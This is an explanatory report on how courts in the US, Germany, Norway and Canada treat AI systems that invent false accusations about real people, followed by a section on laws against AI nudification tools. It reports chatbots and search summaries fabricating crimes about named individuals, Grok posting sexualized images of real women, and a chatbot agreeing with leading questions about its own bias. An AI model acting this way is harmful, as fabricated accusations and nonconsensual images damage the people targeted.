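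On 24 July, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss a claim by Robby Starbuck, the conservative activist whose complaints about Google's models came up at Senator Blackburn's hearing. The claim, which has passed only this first stage, concerns 22 statements by Google's AI products. Nine concerned sexual assault, abuse or misconduct, and four placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Others described a fictitious ex-wife, a criminal record, and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true.

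The ruling is a weaker precedent than it may sound. Delaware judges ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, which Adams treats as much the same as whether a win is possible. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that point. She also took no position on whether claims like Starbuck's are viable.

James Keene's case has passed a somewhat stricter test, because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not just possible. Keene, an author, was once a prison informant for the FBI. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), he alleges that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, described him as serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. He actually went to prison for a drug conspiracy and earned a pardon by helping gather evidence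 against a suspected serial killer. The system probably confused him with the killer. On 14 September, Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene's claim proceed on three of four statements.

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google | Keene v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Georgia state court, May 2025 | Delaware state court, July 2026 | Federal court in Illinois, September 2026 |
| Stage | Summary judgment, after discovery | Motion to dismiss | Motion to dismiss |
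| Readers | One journalist, who did not believe it | Allegedly two unnamed people, his children, colleagues and many other users | Allegedly family, friends and acquaintances |
| Warnings to users | Several, established by evidence | Google says there were some; not yet examined | Disputed |
| Complaints to the company | No request for a correction | Allegedly posts on X in 2023 and 2024, and two letters in 2025 | Allegedly three in 2025 |
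| Outcome | OpenAI won | The whole claim continues | Three of four statements continue |

In February 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel told clients in *Defamation in the AI Era* that early results favoured AI developers. They did, but the main result was Walters's defeat, and his case was unusually weak.

Two other disputes have moved out of court. In Battle v. Microsoft, the output allegedly merged documents about two people with similar names. According to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a court sent the case to arbitration and paused the lawsuit. Starbuck also sued Meta over its chatbot in April 2025. Meta settled in August, and he began advising the company on AI bias. Neither outcome gives future plaintiffs much to rely on, since arbitrators usually rule in private and a settlement leaves the legal questions undecided.

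### Would a reader take it as fact?

Frederick Riehl, the journalist in Walters's case, was very unlikely to be fooled by ChatGPT's false story about Walters. He sat on the foundation's board and already had a press release and a copy of the complaint, which was about the attorney general of Washington state. When he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, it summarized them accurately. He then supplied a link, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open links or retrieve documents. It produced the story about Walters only after he had tried repeatedly. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the story was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

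Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts" about Walters. She relied partly on OpenAI's general warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and on Riehl's own disbelief of the output. According to the think tank AEI, she also relied on the specific warnings he received, including one that ChatGPT had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

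Google has tried to use this ruling in both of its cases, with little success so far. In January, it told Durkin that ordinary users would not think AI Overviews conveyed facts, given the disclaimers that come with them, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). The disclaimer warns that the summaries "may include mistakes". Keene's complaint did not mention a disclaimer, and his lawyers say that none appeared in their test searches. Durkin therefore did not consider the disclaimer in his analysis and left that dispute for later.

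Durkin also thought a search differs from a chat. Riehl had deliberately asked a language model to produce a piece of work, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact, and Google describes search as a way to reach "relevant and reliable information". The summaries about Keene cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the accusations. Google argued that users could have clicked the link and seen the mistake, but Durkin answered that a citation suggests no further research is necessary.

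Durkin is surely right about that. A footnote makes a sentence look checked even if nobody opens it, and a company shouldn't be able to use Wikipedia's credibility to support a claim that isn't in Wikipedia.

A court should give a warning considerable weight if there is evidence that users saw it and it concerns the answer at hand. For example, "I can't open that document" gives the reader a reason to distrust the summary that follows. A notice under every answer is much less useful, because it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, and people learn to ignore it. Law professor Eric Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on his blog, that if general notices were enough, no plaintiff could ever win one of these cases.

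A reader may also act on an accusation without fully believing it. If an employer has two good candidates and reads that one of them stole from a client, she has little reason to check the claim, because she can hire the other. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, has similarly pointed out that rumour and gossip do damage even though people know they are unreliable, and that the law generally lets the victim sue. *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), on the UK Human Rights Blog, quotes him and adds that people tend to trust AI more when it is part of a search engine.

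Whether a reader's disbelief can defeat a defamation claim depends on the state. In Delaware, a plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement, so Riehl's scepticism alone would not have defeated Walters's claim there.

The statement also has to be false, and some outputs are only partly false. In Keene's case, Durkin did not allow a claim over the third statement, that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", to proceed. Keene had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs, so the statement was presumably too close to the truth, even though the conviction was later expunged.

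Two newer suits depend on a similar distinction, between being accused of fraud and being found by a court to have committed it. Sergii Grybniak, who sold crypto tokens, is suing Google and X over output that allegedly said a federal court had found he committed fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for selling unregistered securities. He settled the remaining claims without admitting anything. By Volokh's count, these were the eighth and ninth American suits over defamatory AI output. They resemble ordinary libel suits against newspapers that overstate a court ruling, so judges should find them easier to decide than cases in which a model made up everything.

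### Did anyone else receive it?

In defamation law, a statement is published once at least one person other than its subject receives it. If Starbuck typed all the questions himself and nobody else saw the answers, he has no defamation claim over them. Google argued that his complaint did not identify anyone who had received any of the 22 statements.

Adams found that the complaint alleged enough for the case to continue. Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues received the statements. He also says that in 2025 a woman asked him about assault allegations she had got from a Google AI tool, and another person told him that such a tool had led them to believe he had taken part in the Capitol riot. He has not named either person, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that this would probably become a problem later.

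The largest figure in the case, 2,843,917, comes from the output of Google's AI, which allegedly stated that it had given false information about Starbuck to that many unique users. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to trust the AI's output here while insisting that it constantly invented things about him. Adams replied that she could not assume, at this stage, that the output was never true. She thought it possible that the software tracked its users, counted them correctly and reported the number without being manipulated by Starbuck. She inferred that some of those users had received the statements he is suing over.

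The number is close to worthless as evidence. A language model has no access to records of other people's conversations unless the company connects it to them. If someone asks it how many people it has misinformed, it can generate a seven-digit number the same way DeepSeek-V3 generated a birthday for Adam Kalai. The number's precision doesn't show that it came from a log. Starbuck's lawyers can ask Google for its actual records in discovery, which should make the number irrelevant.

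Starbuck also alleges that the AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike politically. Adams called the theory sensational but let it proceed to discovery. She would not rule out that the software could examine its own design and had reported it accurately. The Volokh Conspiracy had argued the opposite when Starbuck filed the suit, saying that a chatbot's statements about itself are neither admissions by the company nor evidence of how the chatbot works.

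Volokh's position is better, with one qualification. A chatbot can sometimes repeat its system prompt accurately, because those standing instructions are part of the text it works from. If Google's AI had quoted an instruction to disparage Starbuck, his lawyers would have a good reason to demand the real prompt. But a chatbot has no comparable access to its developers' motives. A confession obtained through leading questions mostly shows that the model tends to agree with its users, and a jury might easily mistake it for a whistleblower's account. The developers' instructions, test results and emails would be far better evidence.

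#### When the user provoked the answer

Companies also blame the person who typed the question. OpenAI (2023) argued in its brief against Walters that Riehl had intentionally misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. Google responded to Starbuck's suit with a remark about creative prompting, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

This defence is sometimes fair. If a plaintiff repeatedly asked a model to invent a scandal about him and then sued over one of its answers, the company would have a good argument that he was responsible for it. But the search for Keene's net worth contained no suggestion that he had killed anyone. Starbuck's prompts could matter a great deal, and Google may have records of them. The fairest test is probably whether an ordinary person who wanted to learn about the plaintiff might have asked the same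 thing.

Test searches by a plaintiff's lawyers are weak proof of publication, since the lawyers are on his side, but they can show what output the system was giving everyone else who typed the same words.

### Was the company at fault?

The required fault depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

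Cason considered Walters a public figure, at least on gun rights, but found that he could not prove even negligence. Walters's lawyer argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to ABA Journal, Cason answered that publishers are not negligent simply because they know they can make mistakes. In her view, Walters's rule would have made OpenAI liable for every false output, no matter how much care it took.

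That is a reasonable objection to Walters's argument, but a future plaintiff could make a stronger argument. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Goldman notes that comparing a company with its industry favours the biggest companies, because they largely set the industry's standard.

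During Walters's case, a legal clinic at New York University proposed asking whether a safer design had been available, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. This seems a sensible middle course between immunity and liability for every mistake. For example, the summaries about Keene cited a page that did not support them, so Google could have compared the two before displaying an accusation of murder. Leading models also differ widely in how often they guess, so a plaintiff could argue that guessing is partly a design choice. Google or OpenAI could reply that a model that declines to answer more often is less useful.

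Keene himself can't win by proving negligence alone, because Durkin treated him as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice, according to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) on the website Bot Mutiny.

#### Whether anyone at the company knew

A model's output can't prove actual malice by itself, because a court looks for knowledge or recklessness in people. Volokh says the question is about knowledge on the part of Google the company, "not on the part of the AI". Adams went further, noting that a plaintiff must eventually prove the state of mind of the particular people responsible for the publication.

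This defence is very strong for a company that has never heard of the victim. Nobody at OpenAI knew about Riehl's conversation until it was over. The defence becomes much weaker once the victim has complained.

Starbuck's lawyers built his complaint around that point. He first posted about false output from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, in December 2023, tagging Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. The following February she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department. The 22 statements he is suing over all came after both letters, between 14 August and 17 October.

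This was one of the main ways Adams distinguished Starbuck's case from Walters's. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer to Riehl would be false. Starbuck alleges that Google knew and did nothing, and even that it designed its AI to defame him. Adams also stressed that Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of which warnings Riehl had seen, whereas Google was asking her to accept its disclaimers without evidence.

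But Adams had not seen the letters, and the case may depend on their wording. A letter complaining of invented assault allegations would give Google good reason to expect more of them, but no warning that the model would invent a shooting. Google can argue that it never knew of that specific falsehood. Starbuck can argue that it is reckless to ignore a system that keeps inventing crimes about one man, whatever the next crime is. His argument seems stronger for the repeated accusations than for the new ones.

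Keene says he complained to Google on 27 May, 31 May and after 27 June 2025, and that it apologized each time. His amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, alleges that in June 2026, nearly a year after he last complained to Google, an AI Overview again described him as serving life without parole. If he can prove that, Google can hardly claim it was unaware of the falsehood.

The complaint adds weaker examples. In one, from September 2026, an AI Overview called Keene a "former drug-dealing kingpin." He denies having been a kingpin, but Google will surely point out that he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October, according to Bot Mutiny.

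Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem. A false statement is hard to remove from a model, as Microsoft found with the German court reporter Martin Bernklau. But a company can protect one person without repairing the model, by stopping the product from answering questions about that person's criminal record or by requiring a source that supports the answer. OpenAI used a much cruder measure when it blocked Brian Hood's name. A company is probably not reckless if it tries such measures and they fail, but it might be if it apologizes and does nothing more.

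Making complaints so powerful could let people suppress true statements. A mayor convicted of bribery could write to AI companies and deny the conviction, and a cautious legal department might stop its chatbot from mentioning it. The actual malice rule gives some protection against this, because a bare denial does not prove that the company knew the statement was false. A complaint is more persuasive if it includes something easy to check, such as a Wikipedia page that contradicts the chatbot's summary of it.

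### What harm did it do?

Walters said under oath that the output had not damaged him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual losses. Some false statements, such as accusations of crime, are so serious that courts may presume harm, but Cason held that Walters's admission defeated any presumption. Walters could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which Georgia law requires first.

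Starbuck relies on emotional distress. He fears that someone who believes the accusations will attack him or his family, and says that the FBI is investigating death threats against him. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, does not presume harm. Adams found that distress was enough under Tennessee law too, so she did not have to choose between the two states' laws. Starbuck would still have to prove that Google's output caused the distress, which may be difficult for a political activist who has other enemies.

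The amount Keene wants is unclear. According to Bot Mutiny, his amended complaint gives a minimum of $2.5 million on its first page and "$250.000.000" later, with full stops instead of commas.

The best evidence of financial loss comes from Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor that sued Google. The company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024, and former customers said Google had led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued the company. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* notes that four of the company's officers, whom some AI Overviews allegedly named, are also plaintiffs.

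Wolf River claims $24.7 million in damages for 2024, but Google can ask how many of those customers would have cancelled anyway. Still, Walters had no witnesses like the customers who say why they cancelled. A private business may also have to prove only negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that in January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late.

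Few private victims will have evidence this good. A customer may explain why they cancelled a contract, but a landlord or employer who reads that an applicant is a sex offender will probably not reply.

When Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, no American court had awarded damages over defamatory AI output, according to PPC Land. None of the 2026 rulings in the Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River cases awarded damages either.

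### Are the words the company's own?

All of this assumes that people can sue. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. It forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". If someone calls a neighbour a thief on Facebook, the neighbour can sue that person but not Meta.

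It is less obvious who the other provider would be with a chatbot. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, and Cason did not rely on it in Walters's case, so neither ruling settles whether the statute covers a chatbot's accusations.

The argument for immunity is that a model only processes what other people supply, since its training text comes from others and it writes nothing until a user types something. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, argue this about AI tools for advertisers, saying that the content depends on the user's input and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending the immunity as far as they could, given the policy behind it. According to UTS (2026), Google argued similarly in a Munich case over an AI Overview,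 denying that it had adopted other people's content as its own.

Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, argues the opposite. She is Starbuck's lawyer, so she has an obvious interest, but her main point is a good one. If a falsehood did not exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it, no other provider can have supplied it. Some claim that models merely rearrange existing words, and she borrows Volokh's reply that people do that too and it does not excuse them from libel. Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned the same way at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though in a remark from the bench rather than a ruling. He said that AI generates material that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

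The closest court decisions concern advertising. In Bouck v. Meta, a federal court in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in March 2026 because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped write ads. The plaintiffs still lost because the court later found that federal securities law barred their claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. A court in the same district reached a different result in 2024 in a case where the company used AI only to moderate other people's posts, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* explains. These decisions are consistent if the test is whether the software helped write the offending words.

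Congress could settle whether AI companies are immune from liability for what their systems generate. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that they are not, but it stalled after Senator Ted Cruz objected, Fortune reported.

On present evidence, immunity looks unlikely when a chatbot invents an accusation. Neither Keene's family and friends nor Wikipedia supplied the claim about the murders. The defence would be more plausible if an AI Overview accurately quoted a defamatory web page, because another provider would then have written the words.

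It would also be more plausible when a vengeful former partner tells a chatbot to write to a woman's employer that she steals from customers. The chatbot words the letter, but he supplies the lie and sends it, so his liability is clear enough. The company might still have helped to create the letter in the sense that mattered in Bouck, particularly if the chatbot added convincing details, such as dates and amounts. But the woman would also have to prove that the company was at fault, and it had no way of knowing that the accusation was false.

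Section 230 protects users as well as providers, so people who run AI agents might also invoke it. If an agent like MJ Rathbun posted a defamatory falsehood, its operator might argue that the words came from another provider, the company behind the model. A court could find that the operator helped create the post by setting up the agent and telling it to blog. If the operator won, the victim would have to sue a model developer that had never heard of him and may have seen only part of what the agent was doing.

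## How do courts and regulators outside the United States treat false AI statements about people?

Two German courts have held that an AI system's words count as the words of the company that runs it, a question American judges have so far left open. Each court ordered the company to stop repeating the falsehood. Europeans can also complain under data-protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate, but the best-known complaint of this kind has been pending since March 2025.

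### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam, to a Munich publisher's name. Two searches for the combination, six days apart, produced AI Overviews that opened with "Yes". According to the summaries, the publisher lured customers into subscriptions they didn't know they were buying, billed them after phone calls that had never taken place, and kept changing its name to make itself harder to trace. Google's system had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publisher.

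The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court granted most of the interim injunction they had requested (LG München I, 2026, No. 26 O 869/26).

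In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation, because it can't check other people's web pages in advance and the internet would be unusable without search engines. Google wanted the same rule applied to AI Overviews, but the Munich judges refused because the summaries did more than point to pages. They answered the question in their own words and under their own headings, listed supposed warning signs and gave advice on what to do. Most importantly, they included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

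The judges added that Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone, and that people can navigate the internet without AI Overviews. They also worried about leaving victims with nobody to sue, because the publisher had no claim against the linked websites, which had never accused it of anything.

The lack of a source for the claims is the most convincing part of this reasoning. If a summary accurately repeats a defamatory page, the victim can sue whoever wrote the page, and it is less clear that Google should also be liable. Under the argument about wording and structure, the summary would still be Google's own statement, but a higher court could reasonably hold Google liable only for claims that its system added.

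Google also argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the links. The judges compared such users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German courts already hold publishers liable for a headline that is false on its own, even if the article corrects it. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Judge Durkin reasoned similarly in Chicago about the summaries that called James Keene a murderer.

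#### Free speech and the burden of proof

The judges classed the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh or unfounded. Google could invoke that protection although it is a foreign company. It still lost, partly because the opinion rested on a false factual claim that the publisher was linked to the other companies. The judges also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction, so they saw offering it as mainly a business activity.

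The point about false facts would have been enough. The point about algorithms is riskier because a court that discounts AI-written opinions might suppress some that deserve protection. Readers have an interest in fair criticism of a company, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true. It submitted reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The judges replied that anonymous reviews don't prove what they allege, and that none of these described customers signing up without knowing it. Google might have had a stronger defense if the summary had attributed the complaints to reviewers instead of presenting them as facts.

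The judges granted only some of the publishers' requests. They refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and the publishers had not shown that it was false. They also refused to ban a sentence that appeared in neither summary, though a reader might have inferred it.

#### What Google has to do

Google must not repeat the banned claims, or it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order also applies outside Germany. By the time of the judgment, Google's summaries had changed and even warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. That did not satisfy the judges, because Google had not made a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that the old text would return. They were right to be cautious, given Keene's allegation that Google's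 summaries repeated a false claim about him almost a year after his last complaint.

Google told Reuters that the Munich case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No decision on an appeal seems to have appeared since.

Other courts may approach the question differently. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the judgment with another German decision that did so while applying the same basic principle, that a company is liable for AI output that counts as its own statement. A chatbot company could probably live with a duty to investigate complaints and stop repeating specific falsehoods. Glyn Moody's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Techdirt, 2026) warns that Google could withdraw AI Overviews from Germany if it loses, whereas a chatbot company would have to withdraw its whole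 product. That seems too pessimistic, because the order bans particular claims about two companies, and the judges left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains about it.

### Would a person have won the same case?

An individual could probably bring the same claim as the publishers, and perhaps more easily. The publishers relied on a right to their business reputation, which German courts derive from the personality right that every individual has. An individual can also invoke human dignity, which a company can't. The reasons for treating the summaries as Google's own words don't depend on who the victim is, so they would also apply to a court reporter whom a search summary falsely called a child abuser.

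The subsidiary's name appeared only in brackets, and that was enough to let it sue. The judges did not have to decide whether someone could sue over a summary that left out their name but gave enough details for neighbours to recognize them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only natural persons, so the judges applied ordinary German law instead. They noted that the GDPR generally takes priority over national law where it applies, so an individual's lawyer might have to argue first about the right to erasure, which has its own conditions and exceptions. The judges read the EU's AI Act as giving a person in this position only the right to complain to a supervisory authority.

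### The Hamburg order against xAI

The Hamburg Regional Court, LG Hamburg (2025), had reached a similar result eight months earlier with much less discussion. On 6 August 2025, Grok gave a German user on X a list of organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. One was the campaign group Campact, which supposedly got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered no evidence, so the judges treated the claim as false. On 23 September they banned xAI from repeating it, with the same maximum fine as in Munich.

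Although being called state-funded is milder than being accused of murder, the judges found it damaging in context, presumably because a group that campaigns on political issues depends on looking independent of the government.

They did not count it in xAI's favor that software had written the post. Grok described its statements as based on facts, which they thought would make users trust it more, not less. By presenting the post on its own account, xAI had at least adopted it as its own.

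The Campact ruling is a weaker precedent than Munich because xAI barely defended itself and the legal reasoning takes up less than a page. But it was also an easier case, because Grok's post stood in a public thread under the company's own account and was still there when the judges ruled, whereas Google's summary appeared to whoever typed the search. The same reasoning would fit the violent posts about Will Stancil, which Grok published in the same way, although a German court would need a reason to hear the case. In Campact, the reason was that the post was in German, aimed at German users and about a German association, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*.

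### The man whom ChatGPT called a child murderer

The GDPR requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate, and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can demand correction or erasure from the company and complain to a regulator if the company refuses. Norway applies the law too, although it is not in the EU.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and been sentenced to 21 years. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him on 20 March 2025, pointing out that the story had his home town and number of sons right, and the age gap nearly right. When he wrote to OpenAI, he got a template reply.

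An American defamation claim would probably have failed immediately, because Holmen had typed the question himself and there was no sign that anyone else had received the answer. The GDPR's accuracy rule applies even if nobody else saw the statement, and he doesn't have to show that he lost a job or a friend. This makes data protection particularly useful to private people who discover a falsehood early. Holmen feared that someone in his community would read the story and believe it.

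noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict its use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, which also quotes a noyb lawyer's objection that a "tiny disclaimer" about mistakes isn't enough.

noyb goes too far when it treats OpenAI's general warnings as an admission that ChatGPT cannot comply with the law. The GDPR demands reasonable steps, not perfection, and a company can take every reasonable step and still warn that mistakes happen. The template reply is better evidence of a violation, since a man whom a chatbot has called a murderer can reasonably expect somebody to look into it.

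The case was still pending in late November 2026, according to noyb. noyb had argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Dublin office was small, worked mainly on sales, and had no real control over the model. It suspected OpenAI of using the office to benefit from the Irish regulator's "protection by inaction". The Irish regulator was nonetheless in charge of the case by the end of June 2025. noyb has campaigned against that regulator for years, so its description of "inaction" is hardly neutral, but the delay is consistent with it.

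### Why it is hard to correct one fact

As with the court reporter Martin Bernklau, the model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer could edit. Deleting documents about Holmen from the training data might not help either, since the murder story may not have come from any document.

noyb's request to "fine-tune" the model means giving it further training on examples of the right answer. Engineers could train ChatGPT to respond to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" by saying that it doesn't know. That might not change its answer to the same question in Norwegian, or to a question about fathers in Trondheim who killed their children. The training also adjusts parameters that the model uses for other purposes, so it could make other answers worse.

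No one can prove that the correction worked, either. Even if testers ask the question 1,000 times and never see the murder story, the model could still produce it in about 0.3% of answers. At that rate, there is a 5% chance that 1,000 answers in a row would not include it. The test also covers only one wording of the question.

heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that in an earlier noyb case over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. The article also reports that ChatGPT no longer tells the story about Holmen, a change noyb attributes to web search. Search does not change the underlying model, so the story might return if a search found nothing or a developer used the model without search.

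A regulator would do better to order a result than to prescribe a method. It could require OpenAI to keep its products from describing Holmen as a murderer, test this in several languages, and respond within days if the claim reappears. OpenAI could choose how to do this, whether through training, search or a filter for that claim. OpenAI can also easily delete the original conversation, which was still available at its own link when noyb complained.

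### A cancelled concert in Nova Scotia

Before any court or regulator got involved, an AI Overview about the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac led the Sipekne'katik First Nation, a community north of Halifax, to cancel one of his concerts. MacIsaac learned of the summary in December 2025, when the community confronted him with it. According to his lawsuit, it described him as convicted of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and as listed on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac has said the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name.

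The First Nation publicly apologized, but a few days after learning of the summary, MacIsaac was afraid to go on stage. "I don't know how long this will follow me," he told The Canadian Press, in a story CKOM published.

In February 2026 he sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. He argued that the product was defectively designed, and that Google should not owe less because software, rather than a human spokesperson, had made the accusation. His evidence of harm looked unusually good because a concert organizer had acted on the summary and then publicly admitted the mistake. He also had a legal advantage over Keene, since Canada's Supreme Court declined in 1995 to adopt the American rule that public figures must prove actual malice.

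The case will not set a precedent, however, because MacIsaac ended it before any court tested his claims. Ridder (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that he withdrew the suit on 29 July without giving a reason, and that neither he nor Google answered questions about it. He may have settled or decided that the case was not worth the cost.

### How this differs from American law

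| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Not required for an order to stop | Negligence at least; actual malice for public figures |
| Disclaimers and links | The chance to check the sources did not help Google | Warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters; other judges have yet to weigh them |
| Immunity | The Munich court refused Google the protection that hosts and search engines have | No ruling yet on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's accusations |
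| Usual remedy | An order to stop, backed by fines | Money, though no court is known to have awarded any over AI output |

The courts may differ less on disclaimers than they appear to. The Munich judges noted that the summaries themselves gave no hint they might be unreliable. A specific warning beside the accusation, like the ones ChatGPT gave the journalist in Walters's case, might have been harder for them to dismiss.

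German courts were also much faster than American ones. Campact got its order seven weeks after Grok's post, and the publishers got theirs about four months after the first search. Robby Starbuck waited nine months after suing Google to learn that his case could continue. American judges rarely order anyone to stop speaking before a trial, because the First Amendment makes such orders very hard to justify.

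Most victims first need a quick order, but one would not have compensated MacIsaac for his lost concert. German law generally awards damages only for intent or negligence, so a victim seeking money there faces some of the same questions as one in the United States: what the company knew and what a careful company would have done.

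## What laws apply to those who make, or supply the tools for, sexualized images of real people?

In England, a man who asks an AI system for a fake nude picture of an adult colleague commits a crime even if he never shows it to anyone. Under US federal law, he commits a crime only if he publishes the picture or threatens to. Other rules apply to the company whose model makes the picture and to businesses that sell nudification tools. Minnesota's rules are the strictest because they make both liable whether or not they knew what a user was doing, but a court paused enforcement in October 2026.

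### The person who makes or shares the picture

Since January 2024, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 has made it a crime in England and Wales to share an intimate picture of someone without consent. The Act covers pictures that only appear to show the person, so fakes count. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added two offences, in force since February 2026: intentionally creating such a fake of an adult, and requesting one. Prosecutors have to prove that the person pictured did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe she had. They don't have to prove that he wanted to distress her.

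Without the offence of requesting, someone who typed a short reply to Grok could argue that Grok had created the picture. Parliament also defined "intimate" broadly enough to include breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear. A bikini covers about the same area, so many of the pictures Grok posted would probably qualify if users requested them today.

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize making a sexually explicit fake of someone and then publishing it, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive doesn't require them to criminalize making a fake and keeping it private, although each country can go further.

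The criminal provisions of the US TAKE IT DOWN Act also don't cover images of adults that nobody publishes or threatens to publish. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue for $150,000 or more when someone shares sexual fakes of them, or makes the fakes intending to share them. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, but it still needed House approval.

All of these laws depend on finding the culprit. More than half of victims do not know who targeted them, according to testimony to Minnesota legislators in March 2026. A tool supplier with a website and a bank account is usually easier to find.

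### Minnesota's ban on the tools

The previous month, three women had told a Minnesota House committee that a man they knew and trusted had nudified them. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had been a close friend for over 20 years, had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account, and had nudified more than 80 other women. Another, Megan Hurley, said she missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped find the other women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts their testimony.

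The bill passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines nudifying as making a picture that shows an intimate part not shown in the original picture of an identifiable individual, and that is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual. The person can be identifiable from the picture itself or from personal information displayed with it, so a cropped body captioned with a name and a workplace could count.

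The definition of "intimate part" comes from the state's criminal code and includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so the law can cover a picture without any nudity. The state's lawyers accept this, and say the law covers an image in which software has put a fully clothed man in a Speedo, but not a photograph of a swimmer wearing one. On that reading, the law would cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made from photographs of clothed women.

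Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let users nudify pictures with it, or nudify pictures on their behalf. Nobody may advertise a nudification service. These rules don't cover the user who requests the picture, though other laws may.

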